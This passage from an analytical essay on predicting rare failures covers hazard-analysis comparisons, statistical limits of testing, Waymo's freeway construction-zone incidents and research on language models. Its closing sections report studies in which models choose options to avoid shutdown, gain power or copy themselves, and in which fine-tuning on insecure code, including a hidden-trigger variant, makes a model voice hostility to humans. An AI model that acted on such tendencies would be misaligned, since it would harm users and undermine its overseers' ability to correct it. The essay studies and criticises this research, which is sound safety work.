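The 71% is the most informative of these figures, because accidents can happen whether or not an analyst foresaw them. HAZOP missed nearly 3 in 10 of the hazards that had already turned up in reports. But those reports cover only what has gone wrong so far, and Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may never cause an accident during a system's life. The 89% overstates HAZOP's performance, since it leaves out any hazard that HAZOP does not look for.

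### The fertiliser plant

In a more direct test, published by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, one team used HAZOP and another used STPA on the same fertiliser plant design. Leveson describes it in her 2026 article as the most scientific available comparison of the two methods.

The system removed carbon dioxide from the plant's gases. Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team of qualified specialists, led by people with decades of experience, recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The seal gas supply should have been cut off when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut itself down, but the HAZOP team had not identified that requirement.

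The researchers then gave the design to an STPA team that knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started up. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the system less well. It identified the causes of the incident and the changes the company had since made. According to Leveson, HAZOP had also dealt poorly with missing functions, missing feedback and conflicts between controllers, which fits its known difficulty with anything missing from the diagram.

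HAZOP could not have come out ahead in this comparison, because the researchers chose a plant where it had already missed something. The HAZOP team may have prevented several accidents if the company acted on many of the 436 recommendations, but there is no record of accidents that never happened, so the comparison could not count them. An incident after a good HAZOP study is likely to involve something the study missed. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose plants before knowing what went wrong in them, or also examine plants that had accidents after engineers used STPA.

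Leveson also developed STPA, and she does not report how many findings it produced to compare with the 436 actions. A very long list would be more likely to include the right answer by chance. However, she says that other published comparisons often compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners, which would favour HAZOP.

In the fertiliser study, a team without hindsight found a real flaw that competent people using another method had missed, but the study cannot show how often that happens.

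### Twenty-one students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees in a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and each group wrote a list of safety requirements for the software.

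| Method | Average recall | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

*Recall* here means the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three. STPA's average recall was 44%, and the three methods' averages add up to 100%. That would happen if no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is unlikely when three groups studied the same train door. The researchers probably counted a requirement again each time another method produced it. If so, three perfect methods would each have scored 33%, and the figures show only that STPA produced the longest lists, not that it finds 44% of what there is to find.

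The differences between the methods were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The STPA groups also used nearly all of the two hours, so they may have stopped because they ran out of time.

### Two more comparisons with FMEA

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One of them had already analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had experience with safety-critical systems, used FMEA without looking at the earlier results and found 21. The two analyses took about the same time. Sulaman and colleagues counted 13 hazards found by both methods and 30 different hazards altogether.

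Two of the STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards, so the overlap is 13 entries on the FMEA list and 11 on the STPA list. Capture-recapture gives a total of about 36 hazards with an overlap of 13, and 42 with an overlap of 11. One analyst using one method therefore found between 50 and 62% of the estimated total. The estimated totals may be too high, because the two methods lead analysts to look in different places.

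STPA's developers have said it finds more software hazards than older methods. Sulaman and colleagues found almost no difference in this respect, though STPA gave more detailed causes. They also note that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA were made by people who had introduced STPA or helped to develop it.

A study at the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland comes closest to finding every hazard. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, used STPA on the backup cooling system for a spent fuel pool. The station's existing risk model of that system included 40 ways its 27 components could fail and four errors that operators could make. Koivisto could identify all of these with STPA, and described the operators' errors in more detail than the existing model, which, for example, has a single probability for operators either not realising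 that they need the system or not managing to run it.

But he compared his results only with hazards that the station's engineers already knew about. He also does not say that he avoided looking at their list first, so a complete match is weaker evidence than it would be from a team that had never seen it. He concluded that STPA's benefit to the station's risk model did not justify its use there, and that FMEA is probably better for finding single component failures. He acknowledges that the system is a poor test of STPA's advantages because it is simple and has no automatic control.

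### Why a longer list may not be a better one

All these comparisons depend on counts, which an analyst can change without learning anything new about the system. Koivisto points out that the number of STPA scenarios depends largely on how willing the analyst is to combine similar causes. Similarly, the contractor that wrote "Human error" could have made its log longer by splitting that entry into three.

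The difference can be large when the items counted are combinations of events. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, analysed a fictional but realistic water supply for a nuclear reactor. An ordinary fault tree gave 36 cut sets, the groups of events that are enough to cause the loss. Adding unsafe commands identified by STPA to the tree raised the number to 256.

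In Williams and Clark's example, the supply is lost only if two steam generators are both lost. The numbers fit an ordinary tree with 6 causes for each generator, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, and 10 more for each from STPA, which makes 16 × 16 = 256. If so, 20 new events produced 220 new cut sets. The new events matter, since 100 of the cut sets involve no broken hardware. But Williams and Clark did not yet know what might cause each unsafe command, and a sevenfold increase in cut sets does not mean that they found seven times as many hazards.

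### How much do analysts agree?

Most of the evidence suggests that two people using the same method on the same system don't produce nearly the same list of hazards, and therefore that the method alone doesn't determine what an analyst finds.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems. In EAST-BL, analysts consider what happens when links between people or tasks break. In Net-HARMS, they look for risks in tasks and in how tasks affect one another. The researchers checked whether the same person got similar results on two occasions and whether the results matched a reference list. They used *signal detection*, which counts false alarms as well as misses, so an analyst cannot do well just by listing everything.

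A made-up case shows how the scoring works. Suppose there are 100 possible risks, and experts think 40 of them are real. An analyst picks 30, and 20 of those are on the experts' list. She has 20 hits, 20 misses, 10 false alarms and 50 correct rejections. In a related test, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, turned such results into a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a result no better than chance. With H hits, M misses, F false alarms and C correct rejections, it is

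(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)).

For this analyst it is (20 × 50 − 10 × 20) / √(30 × 40 × 60 × 70), or about 0.36.

In the 2022 study, Hulme and colleagues found weak to moderate reliability and validity for all three methods. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but no method did significantly better than the others.

Analysts also disagree about accidents that have already happened, when they have far more information. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona in which one of Uber's automated cars killed a pedestrian, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. They received the contributing factors, so they only had to classify them and, with some methods, work out how they were connected. Agreement was still only weak to moderate, both between analysts and between one person's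 two attempts. Analysts using CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, agreed with one another significantly more than those using two other methods.

An earlier study, summarised in the 2023 paper, compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65% between those using CAST and by 38% between those using AcciMap, which grew out of Rasmussen's work. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%.

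Two teams that find the same hazard may still rate its severity differently. The two defence contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common (66%). Their ratings were one grade apart on seven hazards, two grades apart on three, and three grades apart on two, which one team called negligible and the other catastrophic. There was often a good reason for the difference, such as one design using more toxic materials. But a manager who had only one of the logs would have had no reason to question its ratings.

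### Adding lists together

Disagreement among analysts is less discouraging if they make different mistakes, because their results can be combined. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the results of people using Net-HARMS with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their combined results matched the experts' much better. Specialists who reviewed the risks listed only by participants thought some of these "false alarms" might be real. A low score in such tests may therefore partly reflect gaps in the experts' list.

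Even when several teams combine their lists, they can miss most of the hazards that are hard to find. In the made-up system with 30 easy hazards and 30 hard ones, one team finds 30 on average, two teams find about 35, and five teams find about 42. The five teams will almost certainly have found all the easy hazards, but only about 12 of the hard ones.

Combined lists also contain everybody's mistakes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that merging unreliable analyses adds false alarms as fast as it adds hits, which can hide the real pattern. This matters more to an investigator, who has to explain one accident, than to a designer, who loses only time by checking a false alarm but may let someone die by missing a hazard. Still, time is limited, and a company with 436 recommendations may hesitate to ask for another list.

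### How complete is a hazard list?

No published figure gives the share of all hazards that a method finds. The 85% from the defence project is a share of an estimated total, the 71% from Suokas is a share of hazards in accident reports, and the complete match at Loviisa is with an existing model. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. They also don't show that one method is generally the most complete. STPA probably helps analysts find missing functions and conflicting commands, as it did at the fertiliser plant, but the evidence that it finds more hazards overall comes from small studies and from counts that depend on how analysts divide up their entries.

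Comparing two hazard lists is much better at revealing gaps than at showing that a list is complete. If two competent teams agree on only half their hazards, each has missed many. If they agree on nearly all of them, either they have found nearly everything or they think alike. A second team with different training is therefore a stronger check than another team from the same office. Caseley and colleagues suggest that companies that cannot afford a second team could track how many new hazards turn up as the project goes on. A list that is still growing is incomplete, but a list may also stop growing because the team has run out of ideas.

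Analysts can be more confident that a list is complete if it covers a few dangerous states rather than their many causes. Koivisto needed only two states for the fuel pool at Loviisa, because the fuel can overheat only if the water falls too low or something blocks the channels that cool it. That claim rests on physics, so another engineer can check it without imagining every stuck valve or operator error. Analysts have no comparable argument for a list of causes, and nearly all the measurements above concern causes or detailed hazards.

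## What can testing and operating experience show about rare behaviour?

An engineer who doubts that a hazard list is complete can run the system and watch what it does. This may reveal behaviour that no analyst imagined, because a test does not depend on anyone's accident model. But behaviour that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in a thousand tests.

### How much does a clean record rule out?

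Suppose a company tries 1,000 prompts on a chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot gives dangerous answers to a fraction r of all prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. When r is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 37%, so the company could easily miss the problem. When r is 3 in 1,000, the chance is about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3 in 1,000.

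When the number of tests n is above about 30, the highest failure rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the chatbot then answers 100 million prompts, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 300,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be zero, but the company cannot rule out 300,000 from its test alone.

Surgeons have also drawn overconfident conclusions from limited evidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The highest rate compatible with this ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. One group of surgeons had already declared keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix,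 which Eypasch called premature, or even irresponsible, on the evidence of a single study.

The rule also applies to parts of a sample, such as an age group in a drug trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 20 of the company's 1,000 prompts were in Welsh, the rate of dangerous answers in Welsh could be as high as 3/20, or 15%. (The exact calculation gives 14%.)

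This works only if the test prompts are a random sample of what people will ask and somebody notices every dangerous answer. Testers can't check the first condition from the test results alone, because they must already know which features of real use matter. Downer found the same difficulty in Boeing's fatigue tests.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators limit a critical system to one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), this still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 airliners over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

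By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years for 1,000 computers running at once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

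Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. A 50% chance of a billion more hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure. This is less than the 3 billion hours needed for 95% confidence because a 50% chance is a weaker requirement.

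Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so a program improves as they work. But they tend to find the most frequent bugs first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 6,380 units of running time and 40 failures, they estimated that it would run for 289 units before the next failure. After 74,364 units and 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054, less than a fourfold increase for nearly twelve times the running time.

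Butler and Finelli extrapolated the falling failure rate of an experimental program as its bugs were removed. Removing the first six bugs had cut its failures from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a ten-hour flight, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time, so testers have to build up part of the running time again after every repair.

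Aircraft that contain software do fly, so engineers must be relying on something besides tests. They often point to the record of the method used to produce the program. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced satisfactory systems in all n of its past uses, and an observer knows nothing else about the method, the chance that the next system will be satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will be unsatisfactory.

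Designers can also have several teams write the same program separately, so that the other versions can outvote one that goes wrong. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

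Pairing a complex controller with a very simple one is more promising. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system in which the complex controller does the work and the simple one can only bring the system to a safe stop. Suppose testers have shown that the complex controller fails dangerously 1 time in 1,000, and assessors put the chance that the simple one contains any flaw at 1 in 1,000. They also allow 1 in 100,000 for a cause that defeats both, such as a misunderstood requirement. The chance of a dangerous failure is then about

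0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011.

The shared cause accounts for most of the combined failure probability, as it did with the two door sensors. The result is much better than we could justify for either controller alone, but it is still 11,000 times worse than one in a billion. The figure for the simple controller is also partly a matter of judgement.

Computers have become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but pointed out that trust in the results then depends on trust in the simulator and in the method used to check each output. A tester who simulates a billion hours must also be able to recognise every failure in them.

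### Failures that need a combination

Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, but programmers have no equivalent test. Software usually fails on a particular combination of events, and it has no counterpart to weight that testers could increase to make that combination more likely.

A device with 30 settings, each on or off, has 2³⁰ possible states, which is more than a billion. Trying them all at one test a second would take 34 years.

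A tester who only wants to try every pair of 30 on/off settings in all four combinations needs eight tests. In the first test, every setting is off. Each setting is then on in four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each setting. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 30 settings. Any two settings are on together at least once, because two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because their sets differ. The first test covers the case where both are off.

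Three of the settings might look like this:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | off | on | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| **B** | off | on | on | on | off | on | off | off |
| **C** | off | on | on | on | off | off | on | off |

Every pair appears in all four combinations, but A and B are never both on while C is off. If the device catches fire only in that state, all eight tests will succeed.

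Covering every combination of three settings takes more tests than covering every pair. There are 4,060 sets of three settings with eight combinations each, or 32,480 combinations in total. A random test has a 7 in 8 chance of missing any given combination, so after 100 random tests the expected number still untested is 32,480 × (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If a failure depends on only two or three settings, a modest number of tests will probably find it.

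Failures may depend on more factors than a test combines. Perrow counted four at Three Mile Island. Real systems also have settings with hundreds of values, and the order of events can matter as well as their combination. Testers can combine only the settings they have thought to list, so testing every combination of cabin pressure and number of flights would not have shown Boeing's engineers the effect of salt air.

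### The chance of seeing something new

The rule of three lets a tester put an upper limit on the probability of an event she has described in advance. She may also want to know how likely the system is to do something of a kind nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate this while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tells the story for software testers, and IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula* describes their formula as one of the most widely applied in statistics.

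The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a company that runs delivery robots has 500 incident reports. Its staff sort them by kind and find 15 kinds that have happened only once. The chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about 15/500, or 3%. A report picked at random from the 500 has a 15/500 chance of being the only one of its kind. The next report compares with the existing 500 much as the picked report compares with the other 499, so its chance of being new is about the same.

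Capture-recapture needs two separate searches, and it goes wrong when some hazards are harder to find than others. Good–Turing needs only one set of observations and works even when some kinds of incident are much more common than others. But the company learns less from it, because the 3% might come from one moderately rare kind of incident or from a thousand extremely rare ones, and the estimate doesn't show how bad they would be. The estimate also depends on how the staff sort the reports. If they split the kinds more finely, more of them will have happened only once and the estimate will rise.

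*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to software testing. A *fuzzer* is a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it misbehave. Böhme noted that a security researcher who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a weakness had no sound way to estimate the risk that one remained. He proposed treating inputs as a biologist treats a sample of animals, with each distinct behaviour of the program as a species.

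If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 40 behaviours have appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 4 in a million. If none of the inputs caused a crash, a crash would be a new behaviour, so its chance should be no higher than that. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit of 3 in 10 million, but the Good–Turing estimate also covers behaviour that nobody has yet thought to call a failure.

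An estimate near zero can mean that a program has little unexpected behaviour, or that the fuzzer has run out of things it can try. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and that nobody can determine in general exactly which code is reachable.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and users then send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt to get more information from each test prompt. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*.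 They measure it by sending the prompt many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.

Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the worst few. Jones and colleagues found that the worst one in a sample grows more dangerous in a regular way as the sample grows. If its probability is written as 10 to a negative power, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks that power by roughly the same proportion. An invented example, in which the power shrinks by a third each time, goes like this:

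| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, running each of 1,000 prompts once would have produced no harmful answer, but the trend is a clear warning. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

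They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the truth were 1 in 100. Their forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

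They also gave a model instructions for various jobs, such as medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance that the model would choose such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently when doing real work than when answering multiple-choice questions.

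Small risks add up over many prompts. If each of 3 million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 95%. The rule of three is based on the same calculation.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked how well it works for larger numbers of prompts, but not for different kinds of prompts. People who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails, and other users find new uses for a model as it improves. Developers can draw test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but neither will include the new kinds of prompts that people write later. Jones and colleagues also didn't compare their forecasts with real use at the scale of billions of prompts, because a test that large would be too expensive. Developers also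 have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method helps with rare examples of a known danger but hardly at all with dangers nobody has thought of.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has one of the largest operating records of any system of this kind. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and a 95% lower rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body separate from Waymo, found an 81% lower rate of injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

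A record of that size settles a good deal about ordinary crashes on city streets. But the human crash figures that Waymo uses for comparison leave out freeways, where it started driving members of the public in November 2025 after more than a year of preparation. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that Waymo had carried employees and their guests on freeways, staged rare events on private tracks, such as a car flipping over, and trained the software on thousands of simulated scenarios. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of Waymo's engineering directors said at the launch that construction work and police activity can be different on freeways.

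On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone. This happened five more times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure near San Francisco (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might prioritise avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone.

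Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere.

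Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November construction-zone incidents, so its injury-crash figures would not include them, however many miles those figures covered. A car that drives through a closed lane while the crew happens to be elsewhere counts the same in those figures as a car that stays out. Waymo's cars can also have an excellent average safety record while doing badly in one uncommon situation. In construction zones, the people exposed are road workers, who get little benefit from a good average.

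By November the situation was no longer new. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as saying that the latest incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May. Littlewood and Strigini's point about repairs applies here, so the miles driven before those corrections are weak evidence about whether they worked. Even if Waymo's cars had handled 300 closures correctly after the corrections, the rule of three would still have allowed a failure rate as high as 1 closure in 100.

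According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, engineers should count past use as proof of reliability only if the software stays exactly the same, past conditions of use match future ones, and someone detects every failure. Software contains many sharp decision points, so a small change in the conditions of use can greatly change its behaviour. Few companies that update their software and expand into new places can meet these requirements.

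### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry has a standard for harm that a vehicle does when nothing in it has broken and its design cannot cope with the situation. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Waymo's case supplies some examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A staged merge that the car handles well | Freeway construction zones, after April 2026 |
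| **Unknown** | A situation nobody considered, which the car handles anyway | The particular layouts of cones and signs that the software was going to misjudge |

Developers deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the design or by keeping the vehicle out of it, as Waymo did when it stopped its freeway rides. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads, and each one they find becomes known. They aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. No search can show that the unknown group is empty, but developers can estimate how fast new scenarios are still turning up, and the Good–Turing method is well suited to this.

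Where a scenario belongs in the table depends on how precisely someone describes it. An engineering director had mentioned "construction on a freeway" before the launch, so that scenario was known. "Construction on a freeway where the software gives priority to avoiding something else" seems to have become known only after cars drove into the zones. A developer who describes scenarios broadly can truthfully claim to know nearly all of them, but will learn little about which ones the car will get wrong.

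California's regulator has a similar difficulty in deciding when to lift its ban. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". Waymo can stage hundreds of closures and police stops, but somebody will have to decide which other situations to include.

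## Is generative AI harder to anticipate than other technology?

The people who choose the "other roadway situations" for Waymo know the car's job, which is to carry a passenger somewhere without hitting anyone. Chatbot makers cannot describe their product's job so briefly, and they have less direct control over how it does that job. This gives some reason to suspect that the behaviour of generative AI is harder to foresee than that of reactors, aircraft and train doors, but it does not show how much harder.

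### Behaviour that nobody wrote

An engineer can check whether a train's doors can open at speed by looking for the rule in the controller's software. A language model contains no such rules. Its developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict text. They then train it on examples of good answers (*fine-tuning*). Finally they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, the developers rate them, and the training adjusts the numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these steps for ChatGPT, where the ratings depend on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

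Developers choose the training examples and ratings, then test how the resulting model behaves. To foresee what it will do, they would have to predict what it will learn from training besides what they intended.

The uses of generative AI are also open-ended. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could type whatever they liked. Doctors surprised pacemaker manufacturers by implanting the devices in children, but the devices were still used only to pace the heart.

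People and other software adapt to the model, too. Users change what they ask as they learn what it can do, and their reactions can feed into its next round of training, whereas the operators' opinion of a chemical reactor's output does not change its chemistry. An AI *agent*, a model that can run programs and use the internet to carry out a task, may also act on text that another agent wrote.

Still, Waymo's driving software also learned from examples, and Rasmussen saw people adapting to every system he studied. Generative AI differs from other technology in degree, so the best evidence on foresight comes from cases where someone asked experts to predict what would happen.

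### From insecure code to unrelated malice

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment that a team including Jan Betley and Owain Evans released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* the following January. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with an unmentioned security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

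The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When the researchers asked it harmless questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave a bored user dangerous advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or people in general want.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions and had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence. After they discarded the incoherent answers, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were clearly harmful, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

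Several controls narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. A model trained on the same flawed code mostly did not either, if the user in the training examples had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers also trained a *jailbroken* model, one that complies with harmful requests. It behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

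The rates varied a great deal with the model and the training data. The rows for other kinds of bad advice come from later studies:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | Almost none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open) | Insecure code | About 5% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | Bad legal advice | 5% |
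| Qwen3-32B (open) | Bad medical advice | 18% |
| Various open models | Risky financial or sports advice | Up to 40% |

Open models are ones whose weights anyone can download. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, so a developer who tried the training on a small, cheap model first would have seen little to worry about. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a certain trigger, it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was there, so ordinary testing would have missed them.

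### Did researchers expect it?

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that before publishing, the team ran "a little survey" that asked people to predict the result without telling them that the team had already found it. People did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers who followed up the work, describes the respondents as experts who found the result highly unexpected.

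Neither account reports how many people were surveyed or how the questions were worded. Ten friends of the research team would be a much weaker sample than a hundred strangers. The wording matters because almost anyone would have said no if asked whether the model would praise Nazis, whereas a "yes" to whether training on bad code might make a model worse in other ways would have been a correct, if vague, prediction. The survey therefore supports little more than the claim that the result surprised the people asked.

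Evans knows of no theory that predicted the effect, and the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* makes the same point. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the paper, one referee calls the jump from insecure code to hostility towards people very surprising. Another referee was not surprised at all, because earlier work had found a single internal pattern that controls whether a model refuses requests. It seemed natural to this referee that narrow training could damage that pattern and that the damage would spread.

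Betley and colleagues answered that the referee had confused two problems, since their model still refused most harmful requests. The jailbroken control supports them. The referee was also explaining a result that was already public, which is much easier than predicting it. The best explanation so far also came after the result, and it sounds obvious in hindsight. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, suggests that malicious code is more likely to come from a generally malicious assistant than from a good one, and that nothing in the training data counters that inference. The model would have seen few assistants that are malicious only when writing Python.

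### How large is the effect?

Critics have challenged the measurements more successfully than the claim that the result was surprising. Eight questions is very few, and the researchers had used them while developing the experiment. They also tried 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. GPT-4o's rate on those fell to about 6%, and the jailbroken model's was about 5%, so the two were hard to tell apart on this fairer test. The second referee noted that every other model in the original study had a rate of about 3% or less on those questions.

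Betley and colleagues replied that they aimed to show that the effect exists, and that its exact size matters less because it depends on the model and the question. They pointed to much higher rates on the same 48 questions in GPT-4.1, and to differences on two larger published tests. They added that a chatbot that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few per cent of the time.

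They also cited the follow-up studies with higher rates in open models. That reply is weaker than it looks because those studies trained models on bad advice, which is closer than code to the advice and opinions that most of the eight questions invite. Betley and colleagues themselves found that the effect is stronger when the test questions more closely resemble the training data.

Later work has added to the doubts about the size of the emergent misalignment effect. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual method counts several kinds of answer that are not really examples of the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rate reflects the effect's overall size reasonably well, but it depends on the judge and the cut-off, and two models with the same rate can behave badly in quite different ways.

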